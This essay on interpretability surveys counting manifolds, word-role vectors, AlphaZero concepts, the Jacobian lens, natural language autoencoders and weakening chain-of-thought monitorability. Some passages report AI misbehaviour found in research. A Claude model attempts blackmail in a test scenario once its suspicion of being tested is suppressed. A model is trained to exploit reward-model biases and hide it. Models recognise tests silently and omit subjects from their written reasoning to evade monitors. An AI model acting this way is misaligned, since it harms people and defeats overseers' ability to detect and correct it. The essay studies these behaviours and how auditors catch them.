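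A circle gives a simplified picture of why a curve helps. Let each character take up 2 degrees, so that an empty line is at the point (1, 0) and a count of 45, at 90 degrees, is at (0, 1). Place line widths on the same circle, so that a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. To detect that five characters are left, rotate the count by 10 degrees, multiply the two points entry by entry and add up:

$$\text{match} = \cos\big(2^\circ \times (\text{width} - \text{count} - 5)\big)$$

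| Count | Width | Characters left | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 0.64 |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 45 | 100 | 55 | −0.17 |

The same rotation works for every width. If the count and width were single numbers, multiplying them would give 45 × 50 = 2,250 for a nearly full line and 45 × 100 = 4,500 for one less than half full. No threshold would work for both.

Haiku does something similar with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens by matching vectors. Some heads "twist" the curve for the count so that it lines up with the curve for the width, a few characters ahead. One such head isn't enough, because three and seven characters left give the same match on the circle, and one of Haiku's heads gave similar outputs for 5 and 17. The model therefore combines several heads with different offsets.

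A plain circle would also put neighbouring counts too close together. Haiku's curve ripples through extra dimensions, which spreads the counts out without making their vectors longer.

To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers took the activation for a count of 42 and replaced its part in those six dimensions with the average for another count. This changed whether the model started a new line. Deleting the six dimensions made a large difference only where a line break came next.

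### Ten features for one quantity

Gurnee's team first noticed the counting through features extracted with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten features cover the whole range of counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activates both and neither means "50". Dictionaries of different sizes had features with nearly the same ranges. This is closer agreement than Leask's team found among dictionaries in general, although some of the counting features still split.

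The ten features and the curve describe the same thing, but the curve is much simpler. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of working with fragments a "complexity tax".

The features were hard to label, too. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the passages that activated them didn't show how they differed. Their roles became clear only when the team tested them on text wrapped at known widths. T-Tech's follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, likewise reports that automatic labels often miss what such features do in counting.

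The team's first attempt, which used probes without features to guide them, also went badly because they didn't know which quantities to look for or on which tokens. Even with features as a guide, the method needs a quantity that researchers can measure, such as the true character count at each token, and nobody can calculate how suspicious a request is in that way.

The counting mechanism also makes mistakes on unusual text. In records of code changes, the string "@@" is a delimiter, and it can be sensible to start counting from there. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example, attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended partly to the "@@" instead, which disrupted the model's prediction of a new line. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that caused serious errors were mostly related to code.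 "Characters since the last line break" is therefore a good label for these states when the text is prose, but it is slightly wrong in general.

This gives the warning from robotics little support. Position in a line is an ordinary human concept that has no unit of its own. Shakey's builders didn't expect every quantity to be a symbol either, and stored the positions of its boxes as coordinates.

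### Sentences as sums of words and roles

Word order poses a different problem, because adding up the vectors for a sentence's words discards it. McCoy and colleagues test a solution that Paul Smolensky, a co-author of their paper, proposed in 1987. At the time, some cognitive scientists thought that neural networks made symbols unnecessary, while others replied that a network could match a symbol system only by implementing one.

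Smolensky's method gives each role in a sentence its own vector, and multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in the vector for its role. Let "cats" be (1, 2) and "dogs" be (3, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Leaving out the verb:

| What it encodes | Numbers |
|---|---|
| "cats" as subject | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| "dogs" as object | 3, −3, 1, −1 |
| Sum, for "cats chase dogs" | 4, −2, 3, 1 |
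| The same for "dogs chase cats" | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

The two sentences now have different vectors. All four numbers depend on both words, so no single number stands for "cats" or for "subject". You can still recover the subject exactly by adding each pair of numbers and halving the sum. For the first sentence this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is "cats". For the second it gives 3 and 1, which is "dogs".

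In 1990 Smolensky wrote that the networks of the time didn't seem powerful enough to learn to represent language. If they ever did, he added, people would still have to explain how the representation worked, and would probably need this kind of analysis to do it. McCoy's team set out to test that:

1. They choose a set of roles, such as "first letter" and "second letter".
2. They train a simple model to find vectors for the words and roles whose combined sums, after one linear transformation, come as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
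3. They put those sums in place of the network's vectors and check whether it still gives the right answers.

The test can fail for some choices of roles. On small recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters, roles based on a letter's position from both ends gave at least 99.98% accuracy in all ten copies of the network. Roles based only on position from the left did poorly, and so did a version that ignored order.

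The largest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks that included arithmetic, logic puzzles and rewriting active sentences as passive. The researchers replaced the vectors for each problem in every layer. With roles designed for each task, average accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below the unmodified model's.

They could also edit the model's internal representation of a sentence. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. The model then usually behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits worked 90.3% of the time on average across 31 kinds. Replacing one word with another mostly required changes only at that word's token. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless they also edited other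 tokens, so a sentence's structure seems to be spread across more tokens than its individual words are.

McCoy's team tested whether the model stores each combination separately, with one feature for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". They withheld some combinations when fitting their vectors, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested on those. The method still worked well above chance in nearly all cases, although not for GPT-OSS's arithmetic. This result would be very unlikely if the network stored each combination separately.

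### How symbolic the network is

People chose the roles in advance, for tasks whose structure they already understood. McCoy and colleagues also point out that a set of roles can pass the test even if it is richer than what the network uses. Passing therefore shows that some scheme of words and roles is good enough, but not which scheme the network has.

In one experiment, researchers examined the vector that a language model computes at the full stop, which holds much of the sentence before it. For complex sentences, positions counted from both ends of the sentence described this vector better than grammatical roles did. On tasks such as forming passives, sets of roles that included grammatical ones worked best. This fits Konidaris and colleagues' proof that a robot's skills determine which symbols it needs.

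A separate decoder, trained to read sentences back from GPT-OSS's own full-stop vectors at a middle layer, got 71% of the complex sentences exactly right. Oddly, it got 96% right when given the approximations instead. McCoy's team infer that the network has a noisy version of the symbolic structure, which the approximation cleans up. Smolensky argued similarly in 1988 that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only ever realise them approximately. The deviations may not be mere noise, though, as they might help with the parts of language that don't follow strict rules.

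These results count against the warning. In GPT-OSS, "polite" works almost like a part that can be detached and reattached elsewhere, much as STRIPS could use BOX2 in a new plan, even though no programmer gave the model roles. But SRI had little trouble combining symbols by rule once it had them. It struggled to keep BOX2 tied to a particular box, and none of these experiments tests that kind of link.

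### Chess ideas that have no name

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could still predict many human chess concepts accurately from the trained network's activations, which suggests that human categories can arise in a system that learned nothing from people.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that the program uses and people don't. AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The method worked as follows:

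1. Find positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero prefer different moves. The stronger version presumably learned something late in training that matters there.
2. Compare the continuation that AlphaZero chooses with ones that it rejects. Find a direction in the network's activations that scores higher at each step of the chosen line, using as few neurons as possible.
3. Check that the idea is teachable. Take an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely finds the right moves in positions of this kind, train it on some of them and test it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
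4. Keep a direction only if activations from AlphaZero's games can reproduce it better than activations from grandmasters' games can. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Nearly three quarters of the remaining candidates passed the last filter, but some of them might not surprise a grandmaster. The filter compares games, and a strong player may know an idea that rarely appears in them.

The team then tried to teach some of the ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first solved a set of puzzles, usually four for each of three ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were or which puzzles belonged together.

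| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, counting AlphaZero's move as correct. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

This is encouraging but far from conclusive. The sample was tiny, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A control group could have tested the second possibility, but the team did not use one with the grandmasters. They did make a similar comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, and lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less than lessons on one idea.

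The ideas are hard to put into words. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The resulting weakness later allows a queen sacrifice. In another puzzle for the same idea, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The researchers describe the idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but admit that it isn't obvious exactly what the two puzzles share. One grandmaster's score on puzzles for this idea still rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

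If the grandmasters did learn these ideas, a person can acquire a concept from a network without being able to put it into words, much as people recognise faces without being able to say how. Such a concept has low legibility, but people can still understand it.

A study of another chess network suggests that the strongest play may depend on less familiar representations. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in deeper ones, whose representations they call "alien". The drop doesn't show that unfamiliar concepts have replaced the human ones, because layers close to the output may keep only what they need for choosing a move.

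### Words for machine concepts

If a network's concept has no name, people could invent one. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue for this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* and cite an earlier version of the chess study in support. They argue that chess players can discuss complicated positions because they share words such as "fork" and "pin", and that people will need similar words for the concepts machines learn.

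Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also think that new words would discourage wishful naming. OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt et al. would add an M for "machine" to the name, as a reminder that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. McDermott wanted to rename UNDERSTAND as G0034 for much the same reason.

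One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary language can express anything. They largely accept this, but ask the reader to imagine having no word for "house" and having to describe one every time. A short word is also easier to combine with others. Another objection is that machines' concepts will converge with ours as models improve. They reply that a machine that surpasses people must know things that people don't, so the gap will grow. The chess results fit that reply, at least for a narrow skill.

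Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector. In one experiment, Google's Gemma model scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word for "good" on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma then gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely good" in this sense, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not good". The difference is small, but the experiment did reveal something about the standard Gemma applies. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good", Gemma refused to give one, and refusals were often its lowest-scoring answers.

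Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly by training new words for seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and wrong ones. On average, using one of these words moved a small Gemma model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples.

The researchers also asked Gemma what each new word meant. To test its replies, they replaced the word in the prompt with its description and measured whether the behaviour was the same. Long descriptions, which a larger model had summarised from Gemma's replies, produced 83% of the change on average, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonym.

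Some of the synonyms were odd. Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to elicit one-sentence answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" shortened its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. An English speaker would be unlikely to guess this use of "lack", so a label taken from a model's own vocabulary can mislead readers even when it correctly describes what the model does.

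People chose the seven kinds of answer, and English already has names for them, so the experiments mostly show that people can teach a model a new word for something they already have in mind. A harder case was "answers that a Gemini model would consider more probable", which has no everyday name. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. But the researchers had defined that category too. Neither paper takes an unfamiliar idea like the ones from AlphaZero, gives it a word and shows that people then understand it.

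### How far the chess results support premise 2

AlphaZero is the best support so far for premise 2, that competent systems don't divide the world into the categories people name. It plays better than any person, and some of what guides its moves seems to fall outside the vocabulary players have built over centuries. We would expect this if Brooks's complaint about ready-made predicates is right.

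That is not enough to support the premise, however. AlphaZero has many human concepts as well as unfamiliar ones. Schut and colleagues designed their search to find the unfamiliar ones, so it can't show how much of the program's play depends on them. Missing predicates could stop a robot, but unfamiliar concepts only leave gaps in a researcher's explanation of AlphaZero, and teaching by example may fill some of those gaps.

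The character count and the word roles show only that it is a mistake to expect one unit per word. The mistake still matters for safety, because an inspector who searched a list of neurons for "subject of the sentence" might find nothing and conclude that the model doesn't represent it, even though the information is spread across every number in the vector.

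## Reading words and sentences out of a language model

Instead of searching a list of neurons or features, an inspector can translate a whole activation into language. Anthropic published two methods for doing this in 2026. Natural language autoencoders, published in May, turn an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the Jacobian lens, published in July, turns it into a ranked list of words. Both methods produce words directly, whereas somebody has to name the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

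### How the Jacobian lens works

A language model picks its next token by comparing the residual stream after the last layer with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. A closer match gives a token a higher score. The logit lens makes the same comparison at an earlier layer. In early layers it often gives gibberish, because the later layers have not yet transformed the residual stream.

The Jacobian lens allows for those later layers. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry says how much one number in the final vector changes, per unit, when one number in the earlier vector goes up slightly. Gurnee and colleagues calculated such tables on a thousand passages of ordinary text and averaged them:

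$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t*, and *t′* is the same token or any later one. Later tokens count because a model may prepare a word well before it uses it. To read an activation, multiply it by the averaged table and then finish as the model itself would:

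$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The norm step rescales the vector, $W_U$ holds the vectors for all the tokens, and softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. Sorting the tokens by these fractions gives the list of words.

Take a residual stream with only two numbers, and average over two passages:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

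The activation (1, 2) becomes (2 × 1 + 1 × 2, 0 × 1 + 1 × 2), or (4, 2). If the vectors for "spider", "web" and "ant" are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), their scores are 4, 3 and 2, so the list is "spider", "web", "ant". Rescaling wouldn't change the order. Increasing the first number raised the second final number by 1 in the first passage and lowered it by 1 in the other. Averaging cancels such passage-specific effects and leaves what the activation tends to make the model output.

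So the top word is often not the next word. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In its middle layers, "spider" ranks high, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in the order the calculation requires.

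The formula always returns a list, even if there is nothing to read. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few they are just predictions of the next token. In the layers between, most lists make sense, but the researchers warn that some don't.

### A small part of the activation with a large effect

The lens assigns a direction to every token. Since there are more tokens than dimensions, you could build any activation by combining enough of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit each combination to a few directions, typically up to 25, and call the set of such combinations the J-space. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of the variance, the amount by which activations differ from one another.

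One experiment compared the part of a concept's vector that lies in the J-space with the rest of the vector. To make each vector, the researchers recorded the residual stream just before the model replied to "Tell me about" the concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space held a median of only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. The researchers then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. If it was about to say "soccer", they could swap soccer for rugby using either the J-space parts of the two vectors or the remaining parts, scaled to the same size.

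| What the researchers swapped | How often the new word reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| The lens's own directions for the two words | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

When they also held the J-space fixed, so that later layers couldn't write the new word back into it, the 5% fell to zero.

The contrast is large partly because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's output. Questions in which the word is only a step towards the answer are a better test. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction in the question about legs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step, similar swaps made the matching new answer rank first 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

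They also repeated the comparison of the two parts on 90 such questions, using directions that they had found for the hidden step without the lens. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest changed it 28% of the time, but only 6% when they held the relevant part of the J-space fixed. This is the most convincing result in the study, because the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that a word the model never outputs will affect its reasoning.

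Swaps of the hidden step, the animal, took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction contains a little of "8" and that swapping it changes the answer directly.

A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for France's. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original word appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap, as number words often did.

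### What the model can do without the words

The researchers suppressed the J-space by removing the ten strongest word directions at every token, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to output next, to avoid disturbing its output along with its internal steps.

Even under the strongest treatment, Sonnet 4.5 remained fluent and did about as well as usual at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive, spotting the odd one out and copying answers from a passage. But its accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. It did worse than an untreated Haiku 4.5 at decoding simple ciphers, completing analogies, summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold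 the steps internally.

A model can represent the same fact both inside and outside the J-space. Given a Spanish passage, the model named the language correctly, and named Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it answered "French" and Victor Hugo. Yet it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Something other than the word "Spanish" in the J-space was keeping its grammar and vocabulary Spanish.

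Gurnee and colleagues did a similar test with character counting, where Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the count along a curve. While Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing text with lines of a fixed width, no number words appeared in the lens, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, number words appeared, and the same change turned the answer from 46 into 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, the answer changed from F to S, although the model never said a number.

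Someone using only the lens would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't counting as it wrote. The researchers point out that harmful behaviour could escape notice in the same way if the model had practised it enough to do it automatically.

The lens can still be useful for safety. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an AI assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. As the model read the scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens's lists. Removing the directions for these and similar words cut the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the removal and in 13 afterward. In most runs it still refused on principle, but its suspicion that the scenario was fake, which the lens had detected, was evidently one of the things restraining it.

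### One token at a time

The lens has directions only for single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so "photosynthesis" shows up as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black". "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, appears as two separate words that a person has to put together. An idea with no name, like some of those in AlphaZero, would have no direction.

A list also lacks structure. If it contains "dogs", "chase" and "cats", it doesn't show who is chasing whom, even if the network has bound each word to a role as McCoy's team found.

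The researchers tried two extensions of the original lens, the template lens and the oracle lens. The template lens covers about 12,700 common words of any length. It finds a word's direction by averaging the model's activations just before the word would appear in passages written by Claude. Swapping the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early and hides the steps before it, and someone still has to choose the vocabulary. The oracle lens produces short phrases without a fixed vocabulary. At an email's sign-off in the blackmail test, one of its phrases was "personal leverage over him". It requires training two extra models, so it loses the original lens's main advantage of needing no training.

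### Turning an activation into a paragraph

A natural language autoencoder also has two trained parts. The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study, and the reconstructor is a copy of that model's earlier layers. They work in sequence:

1. Researchers take an activation *h* from a middle or late layer of the model.
2. They insert it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token, along with a request to describe it.
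3. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
4. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to produce the original activation.

If *V*(*h*) is the description and *R* is the reconstructor, training minimises the average squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns to bring its copy closer to the original. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If these errors are 0.15 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7, meaning the description preserved 70% of the variance.

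The loss does not require the description to be true or even readable. As with the reasoning shortcuts in the digit network, any private code works if the reconstructor can decode it.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained it and the reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read fragments of text and briefly summarized what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This first step recovered about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and the main training raised that to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty during the main training helped keep the descriptions readable.

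The researchers checked whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. These tests don't show whether the descriptions are true, because a false sentence also keeps its meaning when translated.

### Editing a rabbit into a mouse

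Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with a line about a starving rabbit. The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme.

To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the two outputs. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

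Since the edit put the word "mouse" into the description, it may simply have made the model more likely to say "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and then a user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbalizer's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when they steered with a random direction.

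This is better evidence, because the edit changed a reason rather than the answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers seemed unable to reproduce it on the public version of the model.

Both experiments also test the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. They show that a sentence can be turned into a direction with roughly the effect its meaning suggests. Telling a model that even numbers bring a penalty might make it choose them less often, whether or not it had been representing a reward. A stricter test would edit sentences in the same descriptions that are known to be false, and check that those edits have a smaller effect.

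### What auditors found

The descriptions have led to discoveries that people could confirm in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and replacing it with "champagne" made no difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began to suspect that somebody had translated the prompts in some training data into English but left the replies in the original language, and they found such faulty data when they looked for it.

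They also ran a formal test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to have a hidden aim. Its training included invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit these supposed biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents had to find out why the model behaved oddly. Some agents that used natural language autoencoders succeeded without seeing any of its training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The descriptions from the natural language autoencoders were more useful for explaining the odd habits than for finding others.

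The explanation may not have been in the activations, however. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned from the same invented documents. When it wrote about known biases, it could have been reading the activation, or the activation could have prompted it to recall something from its own weights. An auditor may not need to tell these two cases apart, since the knowledge was in the model either way, but anyone who wants to know what the model was using at that moment does.

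The researchers checked more broadly whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. In 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions referred to being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%. The method missed cases in the blackmail test, where it sampled only 50 tokens from each very long response and found fewer references to being tested than the model's own writing contained.

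### False statements, and where they come from

A description's claims about the text the model was reading are easy to check, and many are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about other details were. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training.

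Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several nearby tokens, because recurring claims were true more often. They based this advice on claims about the text, but people mostly want the descriptions for claims about the model's plans and suspicions, which nobody can check by rereading the prompt.

Other researchers later tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's initial summaries. They trained natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tampered with the summaries. First they ended every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Training removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. When they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries, only 9% of the descriptions still mentioned the city after 100 steps,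 and 0.6% after 200. This is encouraging because it suggests that training removes material unrelated to the activation.

Then they had Claude write summaries that were false on purpose. Another Claude model judged the descriptions claim by claim, and gave partial credit:

| Summaries at the start | Variance recovered at the end | Claims judged true before the main training | Claims judged true at the end |
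|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

At first, the descriptions that started from false summaries recovered 0.33 of the variance, compared with 0.61 for those that started from ordinary summaries. The main training almost closed that gap without making the descriptions much more accurate, and it made those that had started from ordinary summaries less accurate.

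One reason may be that Claude usually quoted the last word of a passage correctly even when it invented everything else, and that word matters a great deal for rebuilding the activation. Training on only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary was enough to recover 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn, which would make them wrong but consistent, like the digit network's reports.

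These percentages don't apply to Opus 4.6, whose descriptions were right far more often. The Qwen tests used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. But they show that a developer can't cite 70% recovered variance as evidence that a description is true.

### Whose words are they?

Much of the wording in a natural language autoencoder's descriptions comes from outside the activation. The verbalizer learned to write from human text and what a description should look like from Claude's guesses. It can produce a fluent paragraph about almost any vector. Automatically written labels had a similar weakness, since they scored well even on networks with random weights. The Russian case was convincing because faulty data turned up afterwards, and the description alone would have been only a good lead.

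The Jacobian lens takes its words from the table that the model uses to choose its output, and the averaged Jacobian comes from the model's own weights, so there is no second language model that could add made-up details. The lens also does well on McDermott's renaming test. If "spider" is renamed token 4,071 and "ant" is renamed token 2,280, swapping one direction for the other still changes the answer from 8 to 6. Someone who didn't know the names could recover them by seeing which words the directions make the model output.

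The lens does restrict its readings to words. It matches what it can to tokens and leaves out the remaining 90% or more of the variance. Much of that remainder seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, judging by the sparse autoencoder features that lie outside the J-space. But the model can use it to count characters or to keep writing in Spanish, so it is not just noise.

The interventions support some words much better than others. A successful swap shows that the model uses a direction and that the word predicts what will happen when someone changes that direction. The word may still be an incomplete description, like the label "door" for Kirsh's robot. For most sentences from a verbalizer, nobody has run such a test.

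Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words have a special place inside the network because a language model can act only by producing tokens and mostly takes in tokens as well, so a format close to the vocabulary is convenient for both. They predict that models which also generate images could develop a visual part of the J-space. Their explanation is speculative, but it would explain why language models are easier to read in words than a robot would be. Genghis acted by moving its legs, so it had no use for an internal state that could readily be output as the word "obstacle". Shakey's builders had to connect English-like symbols to a machine that worked with pictures and motors, while a language model's inputs and outputs are already words. This leaves open whether the model's word "spider" has any connection to actual spiders.

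### When the model stops showing its working

The simplest way to read words from a model is to read its chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers. Developers commonly have another AI model watch this text for signs of trouble, but the text is becoming a less dependable source. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

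One of these properties is that a model needs to write its reasoning down to solve hard problems. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives AISI's figures. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. In tests, recent models were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gives no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

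The trend will probably continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better in their basic training also reason better without written steps. The researchers expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

This makes reading activations more important, but it may also make it harder. Sonnet 4.5 depended less on the J-space when it wrote out its working, so a model that writes less may hold more of its steps there, where the lens could pick them up. The lens did pick up 21, 42 and 49, but a 40-minute competition problem involves far more than two intermediate results, and steps that a model has practised thoroughly may never appear as words.

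The lens also needs less computation than a verbalizer. It takes only one multiplication by a stored table per layer, so a company could run it on large numbers of conversations and flag some for review. A verbalizer has to write about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Someone therefore has to choose which tokens of a long transcript to examine, which is harder when the model's written reasoning contains no clues.

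## Whether training on text ties a model's states to the world

When Anthropic's researchers swapped the "spider" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the "ant" direction, the model's answer for the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. So the model uses the direction, and "spider" is a good name for it. But if everyone had always written that spiders have ten legs, a model trained on those texts would answer 10, and the swap would still change its answer to 6. Researchers could read that model's "spider" direction just as easily, even though it would lead to a false answer.

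Philosophers also disagree about whether such a direction is about spiders at all, or only about how people use the word.

### A thousand grounded words

Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, thinks language models haven't solved it. *Language writ large* (Harnad, 2025), written as a dialogue with GPT-4, distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. The verbal version requires a machine to converse as well as a person. The robotic version also requires it to do what people can do with the things they talk about, such as recognising a cat and picking it up. Harnad thinks only the robotic version requires grounded words. Not every word has to be grounded this way, since words such as "if" don't refer to anything you can point to.

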